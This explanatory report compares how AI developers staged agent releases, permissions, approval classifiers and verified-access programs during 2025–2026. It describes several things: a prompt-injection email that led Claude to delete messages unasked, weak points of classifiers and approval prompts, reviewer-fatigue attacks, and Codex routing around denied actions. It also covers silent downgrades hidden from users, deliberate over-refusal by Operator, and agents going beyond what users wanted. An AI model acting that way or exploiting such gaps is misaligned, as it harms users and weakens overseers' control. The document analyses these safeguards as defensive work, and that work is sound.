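Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* describes a rollout that began in small steps. Access grew tenfold after three weeks, and another two months passed between clearing the waitlist and opening the extension to every Max subscriber. By 18 December 2025, 114 days after the start, anyone on a paid plan could install it. Anthropic dates general availability to 26 August 2026, exactly a year after the pilot began. The beta had been open to every paying customer for more than two-thirds of that year, so general availability changed the label and the product more than it changed who could use the extension.

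Anthropic also gave the agent more freedom as it added users. When it expanded access to 10,000 users in September, it also let Claude run longer tasks that continued when the user switched tabs. At the end of that month, the extension got a new default model and could work across several tabs at once. In November, Anthropic added scheduled tasks and let users approve a plan once and have Claude carry it out without asking again. At general availability, Claude began to approve its own actions where a classifier labeled them safe.

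Adding users, scheduled tasks and a new model together makes the evidence from each stage harder to use. If an unusual fault had appeared in late November, Anthropic would have had to work out which of the three changes caused it. It would be cleaner to keep the abilities fixed while adding users, and to try each new ability on a small group first. However, newer models were better at resisting attacks, so keeping early users on the old one would have left them less safe. That justifies changing the model, but not adding unattended tasks on the same day.

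### Muse and Dots

Meta took nearly the opposite approach with Muse, staging the release by region and feature instead of by user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the agent as free for most uses and available on phones and the web, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives its minimum age as 18. Blake's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (2026) reports that the Canadian release followed ten days later. Meta left support for its AI glasses and a fully encrypted version for later.

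A pilot of 1,000 people can catch common faults before they affect many users, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If a fault strikes one user in 10,000, it has only about a 10% chance of appearing even once in a pilot of that size, and about a 63% chance in a pilot of 10,000. Among 10 million people, the same fault would strike about 1,000 before anyone fixed it. Meta skipped a public pilot, so it relied more heavily on its tests before launch and on a separate system that checks what Muse sends to the internet.

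OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that keep working between conversations. Adults on the Pro and Business Premium plans got them first, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Enterprise customers got a beta that was off by default. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing Dots on the $20 Plus plan by 20 November. OpenAI opened them to all Plus subscribers on 2 December.

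OpenAI expanded both the agent's audience and its permissions that day. Dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager, and US Plus subscribers could have it make purchases with their approval (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). A new activity view let users watch, stop or redirect background work. OpenAI also plans to turn Dots on by default for enterprise customers after 13 January, and such a change can matter as much as a formal launch because many people never change their settings.

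### Why an API release is different

In a consumer product such as Operator, OpenAI runs the browser in which the agent acts, so it can stop a task directly if, for example, the user looks away from a sensitive site. With an API, the customer's software sends the screenshots, receives the model's proposed actions and carries them out on a computer the customer chooses. OpenAI can still refuse a request or issue a warning, but the customer controls whether the actions are carried out. This makes it harder to manage the risks that OpenAI identified when it opened Operator's model to developers, which were editable instructions, automated volume and use outside a browser.

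OpenAI restricted the API preview to selected developers in its usage tiers 3 to 5, which depend largely on how much a customer has spent. It kept its checks for prompt injection and sensitive sites, but delivered them as warnings to the developer. It also looked for signs of bulk misuse and provided a ready-made isolated environment, which it recommended but did not require.

The model was also less reliable outside a browser. It completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary work on a desktop computer, and OpenAI advised developers to have a person oversee such work. Red teamers found that the existing safeguards helped, but OpenAI still expected some mistakes and misuse.

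Anthropic released computer use to developers first, in October 2024, and gave consumers a browser version ten months later. It argued that starting early would reveal safety problems while models were still fairly weak.

Before the Chrome pilot, Anthropic found that the extension, with its new safeguards, resisted prompt injection better than the computer-use feature it already sold to developers. It still capped the extension at 1,000 people, while any developer could use the other product. The tighter limit makes more sense because the extension works in a person's own browser, with email and other accounts already logged in, while a careful developer can run computer use on an empty virtual machine. But a careless developer can connect computer use to anything, and the open API did nothing to separate careful developers from careless ones.

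### Coding agents moved faster

Codex reached the $20 Plus plan 18 days after its first users got access. Dots took 64 days to reach the same plan, and Claude for Chrome took 114 days to reach Anthropic's cheapest paid plan. Claude Code went from research preview to general availability in 87 days, while Claude for Chrome took a year. Jules is the main exception to the shorter previews for coding agents, because Google limited it to selected testers for 160 days.

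The faster pace for coding agents was partly justified. Programmers usually keep their code under version control, so they can restore an earlier version, and they can review an agent's work before it goes into the finished product. At launch, Codex ran in an isolated cloud environment without internet access, so it had few chances to load a malicious web page or send data to outsiders. OpenAI added optional internet access on the day it opened Codex to Plus subscribers. A browser agent has to work on live sites from the start, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

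Those protections don't automatically carry over to other work. Anthropic built Cowork on the same foundations as Claude Code, but intended it for office tasks such as sorting and editing files on the user's own computer. Most people don't keep those files under version control. Cowork still reached the cheaper Pro plan four days after its launch on Max. Anthropic restricted it to folders that the user chose, which limits the damage it can do, but four days is too short to learn much about how less technical people will use such a tool.

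The two kinds of agent are also merging. In December 2025 Anthropic linked its Chrome extension to Claude Code, so the coding agent could build a web page and test it in the browser. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a later version in which the extension's side panel runs as a Cowork session, first on the Max, Ultra and Team plans and then on Pro. In the combined product, one agent may have access to a user's browser, local files and terminal. Previewing the parts separately might not reveal how an attack that begins on a web page could spread to the files.

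### Why Europe often waits

OpenAI launched Operator first in the United States. It left the EEA and Switzerland out of the first release of ChatGPT agent, saying only that it was still working on access. With Dots, it excluded Pro users in the UK too. Ortiz attributes the Dots delay to the extra time needed for regulatory approvals.

A regional delay can still make a product safer for those who wait. Europeans received Dots after American subscribers had spent two months finding its faults. But a developer that chose regions mainly to limit early harm would probably begin with a small country, and both OpenAI and Meta began with the United States, their large home market. Starting at home is sensible because a company knows the law there and can support customers more easily, but these reasons have little to do with how dangerous the agent is.

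### Safety, revenue and computing power

Several of the agents in the table, including Operator, Claude for Chrome and Dots, went first to subscribers paying at least $100 a month. One could therefore see staged access as a way to sell subscriptions and ration computing power, which companies can justify publicly on safety grounds.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that Dots began on the Pro plan because they needed a lot of computing power, and because a limited rollout would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that subscriptions from heavy users of Muse help cover its computing costs. Elon Musk has called the rival Grok Bot's costs unsustainably high (Forlini, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*, 2026).

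The expansion of Dots supports the sceptical view. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports OpenAI's explanation that Pro users had helped make the agents more reliable. But the company's most concrete evidence was about cost. GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and OpenAI had begun to send some of the agents' work to cheaper models. Plus subscribers therefore did not get quite the same agent that Pro subscribers had tested in September, when Dots ran on Astra.

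Comparing agent releases with those of less risky features helps test whether OpenAI stages agents for safety. In October 2026, it introduced a slide editor on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and a feature that suggests replies for programmers on Pro alone. Neither poses much danger to the public. If OpenAI routinely gives harmless features to its best-paying customers first, releasing an agent in the same order is weak evidence of a safety motive.

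The staged rollout of ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, is even harder to explain on safety grounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released the agent in stages by subscription plan on the web and on phones, but released it to everyone at once, including free users, through its desktop app. Anyone with a suitable computer could therefore use it without waiting.

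A high price offers some protection. It keeps the first group of users small and makes banned accounts expensive to replace. A spammer who needed 100 accounts at $200 each per month would pay $20,000 a month, while 100 free accounts would take only the effort of creating them. But a fraudster who needs a single account can easily afford it, and a payment card doesn't show that its owner is trustworthy.

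Price also affects who tests the agent. OpenAI described its Pro subscribers to reporters as power users and eager early adopters. These users may push an agent harder and report faults more clearly than most. They may also notice a suspicious request sooner, so their experience could make the agent look safer than it will be for everyone else.

Claude for Chrome is the best evidence on the other side. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* lists the Max plan at $100 or $200 a month, and Anthropic still made most of those subscribers wait. A company concerned only with revenue would have let them all in. The cap could also have saved computing power, but Anthropic's announcement was mostly about attacks the company could not yet stop. Safety seems to have influenced the pace of that pilot, while computing costs probably mattered more for Dots.

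### Whether anyone published a measurable condition

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set a numerical safety target in its launch announcements for these browser agents. Anthropic came closest when it promised to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before widening access to Claude for Chrome. Those rates can be measured, but the promise leaves Anthropic to decide when they are low enough.

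Anthropic did publish results when it expanded access. The rate was 11.2% at the start of the pilot. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reported about 1% in November 2025, when the company opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure progress precisely. Anthropic also warned that 1% was still a meaningful risk.

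A fixed number would also have had problems, because attackers improve and a company could meet its target by keeping an old test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its original test once no attack succeeded against its newer models. On a harder test with attacks from professional red teamers, the best model and safeguards of November 2025 let 16.7% of attacks through. These attacks were selected for their strength, so ordinary users would have faced a much lower rate. Even so, a condition based on the test used in November would have allowed Anthropic to expand access while a serious weakness remained.

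A better condition would combine a target with a rule for updating the test. Before each expansion, a developer could commit to having outsiders write new attacks, publish the attack success rate it would accept, and delay the expansion if the agent exceeded it. The attacks could stay private. This would slow releases and occasionally embarrass the developer with a public failure, which may be why companies prefer to announce their results after deciding to expand.

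## Limits on what a newly released agent may do

A developer can also stage a release by keeping the same users and gradually giving the agent more permissions. For Operator, OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. Operator had to ask before paying for something like shoes, where a mistake is a minor problem, but it refused to buy shares at all because a mistake there can cost far more.

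### Refusals, blocked sites and confirmations

Developers can make an agent refuse whole types of tasks. Operator, for example, refused banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. They can also block categories of websites, as Anthropic's Chrome pilot did with financial services, adult content and pirated material. Site blocks are a blunt control, because they stop an agent from downloading a bank statement as well as from transferring money out of the account.

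A confirmation requirement lets the agent do a task but makes it get the user's approval before a consequential step. Operator, for example, would draft an email, then ask whether to send it. The pause gives the user a chance to catch the model's mistakes, as well as actions caused by prompt injection.

In watch mode, which applied to email and some other sensitive sites, Operator stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This showed that someone was present, but not that they were paying attention, and it removed much of the point of delegating the task.

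Refusals and confirmations depend mostly on the model's training, so they can fail when the model misjudges a situation or an attacker misleads it. Before its Chrome pilot, Anthropic tested Claude with a malicious email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons and that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the messages without asking. Anthropic's new defences stopped that attack, but the weakness is general. Ordinary software can instead enforce a site block or a pause, and text on a web page can't change what that software does.

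### What Operator's controls left over

According to OpenAI's figures from January 2025, Operator made 13 errors in a 100-task trial without safeguards, and five were serious. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk by about 90%, which would leave roughly 13 errors per 1,000 tasks, five of them serious.

This estimate assumes that the trial tasks resembled real ones and that confirmations prevent serious and minor errors equally well. The trial had only five serious errors, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, and between about two and 11 serious errors could remain per 1,000 tasks.

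The estimate depends even more on the user. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. If confirmations were the only protection, cutting serious errors by 90% would require users to catch about 98% of the errors they were asked to confirm. If they caught only half, 27 serious errors would remain per 1,000 tasks instead of five.

Operator also refused 94% of high-risk tasks in an artificial test set. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were of this kind, which is only a guess, about one would get past the refusals, and it would still be subject to confirmations and watch mode.

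This caution made Operator less useful. It passed only 55% of a set of ChatGPT tests for needless refusal, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Tests of this kind tend to use harmless requests that look suspicious, so the result doesn't show how often Operator would have refused everyday tasks. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release over-cautious and later relaxed the refusals. The version of Operator based on o3 needlessly refused 13% of requests in a test of agent tasks, down from 30%, according to OpenAI. It also refused more of the harmful tasks and asked for confirmation slightly more often, in 94% of the cases that needed it. This is roughly how staged permissions should work, although much of the improvement probably came from a better model.

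### Passwords and payments

Developers keep agents out of some steps. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand control back to the user to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. With the user's permission, Google's password manager can sign in to a site without showing the password to the model. 1Password does the same for Claude.

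If an agent never receives a password, a prompt injection can't make the agent reveal it. The account itself is less protected, because the agent can still act inside it once signed in.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) applies the same idea to payments. The agent never receives the card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Users review the items and the total, choose a card, and approve with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The scan is good evidence that the cardholder approved the purchase, but it can't show that they read the order.

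### Sandboxes and network access

A coding agent can write and run almost any program, so no list of forbidden actions would be complete. Developers therefore also restrict what those programs can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system on a user's own computer by default prevents Codex from writing outside the current project folder and blocks its commands from using the network. Codex must ask before it exceeds either limit.

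Codex can't directly alter the project folder's records of earlier versions, which a user would need to undo its mistakes. OpenAI recommends giving Codex read-only access to folders without version control. Codex's web searches use an index that OpenAI maintains, because live pages are more likely to contain a fresh prompt injection.

Programmers often need to download software packages, which an agent without network access can't do. The cloud version of Codex installs them during a setup phase with network access, then removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts work offline. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's own staff use Codex with partial network access, so it can reach expected addresses freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

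Chrome's agent needs access to the live web, so Google limits which sites it can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which a separate check decides which sites are relevant to a task. The agent may read some of these sites and may click or type on a smaller group. A malicious recipe page could then mislead the agent about ingredients without giving it a route to the user's email. Google's first version enforced only a single list of sites where the agent could both read and act.

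### How the defaults changed

Developers have loosened some of these limits since 2025 and tightened others.

| Product | What the limit covers | Earlier default | Later default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, then ChatGPT agent | Running code | No terminal | Terminal with downloads restricted mainly to images and certain datasets |
| Claude for Chrome | Financial sites | Blocked | Open with the user's permission |
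| Claude for Chrome | Purchases | Allowed after confirmation | Prohibited |
| Claude for Chrome | Ordinary actions | User's approval, with an optional autonomous mode | Automatic check, when the side panel runs as a Cowork session |
| Chrome's auto browse | Payments | User approves or completes them | User completes them |
| Codex | Network access for commands | Off | Off |
| Claude Code | Commands | User approves each one | Classifier approves or blocks each one |

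ChatGPT agent gained a terminal but kept watch mode. OpenAI also disabled memory for the agent at launch so that an attacker couldn't use it to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that needed it and in every financial transaction tested. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the last version of Operator had refused 98%.

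Anthropic loosened some limits on Claude for Chrome and tightened others. By late 2026 it had opened financial sites to the agent, subject to the user's permission. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions as prohibited in every mode. Letting an agent read a bank balance but not spend it seems sensible, since a mistake in reading the balance does far less harm.

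The largest change was in Claude Code. It used to ask before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had set it otherwise. From August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking. A slower check, which writes out its reasoning, then reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

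The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something dangerous. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides instead.

OpenAI's optional automatic reviewer for Codex changes who reviews a request, but it doesn't expand the folders Codex can access or turn on the network, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person, but the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user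 after the other three.

The sandbox limits the damage from those 9,280 actions even if every one is a mistake. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, so its default protection relies more on the classifier being accurate.

### How carefully people approve

Anthropic replaced manual approval because it had evidence that users weren't really reviewing the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were willing to object when given a question they could think about.

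In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

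The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so people at work may well do better. But the stakes were equally low throughout each session, so fatigue or habit explains the decline from 17% to 5% better than low stakes do. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because agents get more done when they stop less often.

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding human approval to the classifier would have achieved very little at this level of attention. If Operator's users had been equally inattentive, confirmations would have left about 44 of the 50 serious errors per 1,000 tasks. The comparison is weak, because most people understand a shopping order more easily than a line of code. Still, it shows that OpenAI's 90% figure depends heavily on users reading the confirmations carefully.

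Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

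That is probably right for many of them, but the people who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who start. Some cautious users may have given up earlier. And an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and traces 105 of them partly to gaps in the user's review of the agent's actions. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt included too little information for them to judge the action. Some cases fell into both groups. Because the study covers only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong.

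### How often an agent should ask

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It describes a hypothetical case in which one guard sends a reviewer five approval requests and another sends hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is clicking out of habit and approves the malicious one, so the guard that sends more requests gives the worse result.

Anthropic's experiment allows a rough calculation of how selective an agent can be about asking for approval. If it asks about everything, a tired user catches about 5% of dangerous commands. If it asks rarely enough to keep the user as alert as at the start, the user catches about 17% of the dangerous commands it asks about. The selective agent therefore does better if it asks about at least 30% of dangerous commands. This assumes that attention depends only on the number of prompts, and both catch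 rates are low, but it suggests that cutting out routine questions reduces safety less than one might expect.

An agent that asks only before irreversible actions may rarely need to ask. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents took through its API were irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and almost half were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo. An agent that mostly sends emails would have to ask far more often.

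An approval prompt that described an action's consequences would give the user a better chance of noticing a harmful one. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For instance, sending a file to a colleague is harmless unless the agent copied confidential data into it ten steps earlier. Attackers may also try to exploit reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's work on attacks that deliberately cause approval fatigue or show the reviewer a harmless-looking summary.

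Asking less often means relying more on the classifier, which also makes mistakes. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The reviewer for Codex did somewhat better, catching 90.3% of artificial cases of this kind.

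Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is an improvement, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For most other work, the evidence favours running the agent in a sandbox, automatically reviewing actions that reach outside it, and asking the user a few well-explained questions about actions that can't be undone.

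The agent should not use past approvals to decide which questions to stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. An agent that treated those approvals as preferences would drop questions fastest for the users paying the least attention.

### Agents that start work unprompted

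Confirmation works best when the user has just made a request. Someone who asked for running shoes a minute ago can easily see that the basket contains sandals. Agents such as OpenAI's Dots now start tasks themselves and continue between conversations, so a request for confirmation may arrive hours later, during a meeting, about something the user never asked for. The user then has to work out whether the task was a good idea before deciding whether to approve the step.

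Watch mode suits background agents even less, because the user is usually away. If the agent pauses until the user comes back, it may do nothing all night, and if it keeps working, nobody is supervising it.

Google's background agent, Gemini Spark, asks for confirmation before every task that involves browsing. It can then continue in a remote browser after the user closes the computer, but it stops if a site prompts it to sign in. When Claude Code runs unattended, the program ends if its classifier blocks too many actions.

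Automatic review is also harder for proactive agents. Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent decides to do on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. That is a good rule for a coding assistant, but applied strictly to a proactive agent, it would block most of what the agent is meant to do.

The main alternative is for users to give permission in advance. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that users choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time. Users must still approve each purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, but Steele reports that OpenAI expects them to delegate more purchases over time. A spending limit would be a natural next step, since it would cap the loss even if nobody checks the order.

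People may find it hard to set such rules well. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests plain-language rules about everyday consequences, such as spending, sending and deleting, with people who have no software background. Many programmers have set very broad rules. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

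## Verified users and different safeguards on the same model

Permissions that users set for themselves only help if the user means well. For abilities such as breaking into computers or designing viruses, a developer also has to consider who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore run verified-access programs, often called "trusted access", for vetted people and organisations.

### One model, two products

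Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but only vetted users can use Claude Mythos. The two differ in their safeguards, mainly a set of classifiers that check requests to Fable for signs of misuse.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable to turn a known flaw in a web server into a working attack. A classifier flags the request, and a less capable model answers it instead. At Fable 5's launch, this fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was much more useful than a refusal. Mythos answers the same request when it comes from an approved security tester.

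The fallback also limits what an attacker can gain, because flagged requests are answered by Opus 4.8, which was already public. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of the fallback. Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus on skills such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A request that the classifier misses still reaches the full model.

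### From 50 organisations to everyone

The split began with Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that received the model for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

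Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws. They were also to share what they learned with the wider industry, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

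On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members, bringing the total to roughly 200. They came from more than 15 countries and included more organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

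In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to everyone and called the model's safeguards robust enough. The two statements are partly compatible, because Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise. The company chose to block many harmless requests instead of waiting for better classifiers.

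The table shows how the public and restricted versions developed during 2026.

| Date | Public version | Restricted version | Who could get the restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | None | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members, with selected biologists to follow |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | A set of vetted US organisations |
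| 6 October | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Security organisations and individuals, by application |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Applicants in security and life sciences |

Access to a Mythos model was at first offered by invitation to large institutions. Within six months, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply for it.

### What Fable blocked

At launch, Anthropic listed three subjects that would trigger the fallback. The first was cybersecurity, including the steps around an attack, such as scouting a target and moving through its network. The second was biology and chemistry, where the classifiers caught most requests of any kind. The third was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model.

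Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent them completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

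Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but how often users saw a fallback depended on their work. A novelist might never see one, while a biologist would have seen one almost every time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users.

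Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction only in a 319-page system card. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Fable silently downgraded some requests related to advanced AI development. Someone using Fable to build an AI model could receive weaker help without knowing it.

AI researchers protested within a day, including Jeremy Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who had been torn over GPT-2 in 2019. Howard proposed the reverse policy, in which the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work while everyone else could. Anthropic apologised on 10 June for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would show users every such fallback and return a reason for each refusal on the API. But it kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and the risk of helping foreign adversaries.

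A secret downgrade has one security advantage, because an attacker who sees each fallback can learn which wording avoids it. But it also corrupts honest work, because a researcher who compares two models, or relies on one to check an experiment, needs to know which model produced the answer. Anthropic already told users about its cyber and biology fallbacks, where the possible harm was greater, so secrecy here would have been hard to defend.

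### Making the safeguards more precise

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards when it restored the model, which the US government had ordered withdrawn in June. It added a classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and began to reduce these false alarms later in the summer.

In August it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, written with advice from outside experts, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and help with clinical tasks. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the fallback model, so professional biologists gained much less than doctors and students.

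Anthropic uses the blood pressure drug captopril to show why biology requests are difficult to divide into safe and dangerous. To develop the drug, which treats high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that reads only the request may be unable to tell whether someone wants the drug or the poison. More training can help with questions about medicine or school biology, but for work like this the developer needs to know something about the person making the request.

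Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session after the September changes to the cyber classifier. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let Fable look for flaws in software, though it still couldn't write exploits for them. Because the classifier had fewer subjects to block, the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate it became.

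Benchmarks indicate that the safeguards still reduce performance for ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work in a terminal, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Since they are the same model, the difference of about five percentage points probably comes mostly from the safeguards. The effect is modest for most programmers and falls mainly on those whose work resembles hacking.

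### The November terms

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both versions, at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. Mythos users therefore pay nothing more for their extra access, but they have to apply for it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers to the Life Sciences Verification Program.

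Approval in cybersecurity or biology doesn't carry over to the other field. A security firm with the highest cyber access is still subject to the biology safeguards, and the first plans for the biology program kept the cyber safeguards in place. This sensibly limits the damage from a mistaken approval, because no applicant gets both sets of dangerous abilities from one check.

Fable 5.2 has two fallback models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's apps send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. API customers have to set up the fallback themselves.

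Anthropic probably uses an older model for cyber requests, rather than Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 is too good at hacking. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one of Anthropic's simulated cyber exercises, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to vetted users, scored 61.7%. So Opus 5.5 also needs one version for the public and another for vetted users, and the Cyber Verification Program covers it as well as Mythos. As ordinary models improve, a developer that relies on fallbacks will have to keep old models running or accept a more dangerous fallback.

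### How someone gets access, and loses it

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes an online portal where applicants sign in and apply as individuals or organisations. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide a legal name, address and registration number, and an administrator applies on behalf of all the staff.

Applicants then describe their security work, which determines the tier they can apply for.

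| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

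An approved security analyst might use Defense Access to confirm that a reported flaw is real. A firm hired to test clients' networks by breaking into them would need Red Team Access, which requires more evidence. An established testing firm can qualify with a single public credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm can qualify by meeting a longer list of requirements, including two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. It moved existing Glasswing members into this tier.

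Organisations must also attest to their own security. For Red Team Access, they confirm that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and use a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules technically. For example, in its developer console, it deactivates access for any group of users whose settings don't comply. It can't verify background checks in the same way, so it relies partly on applicants' honesty.

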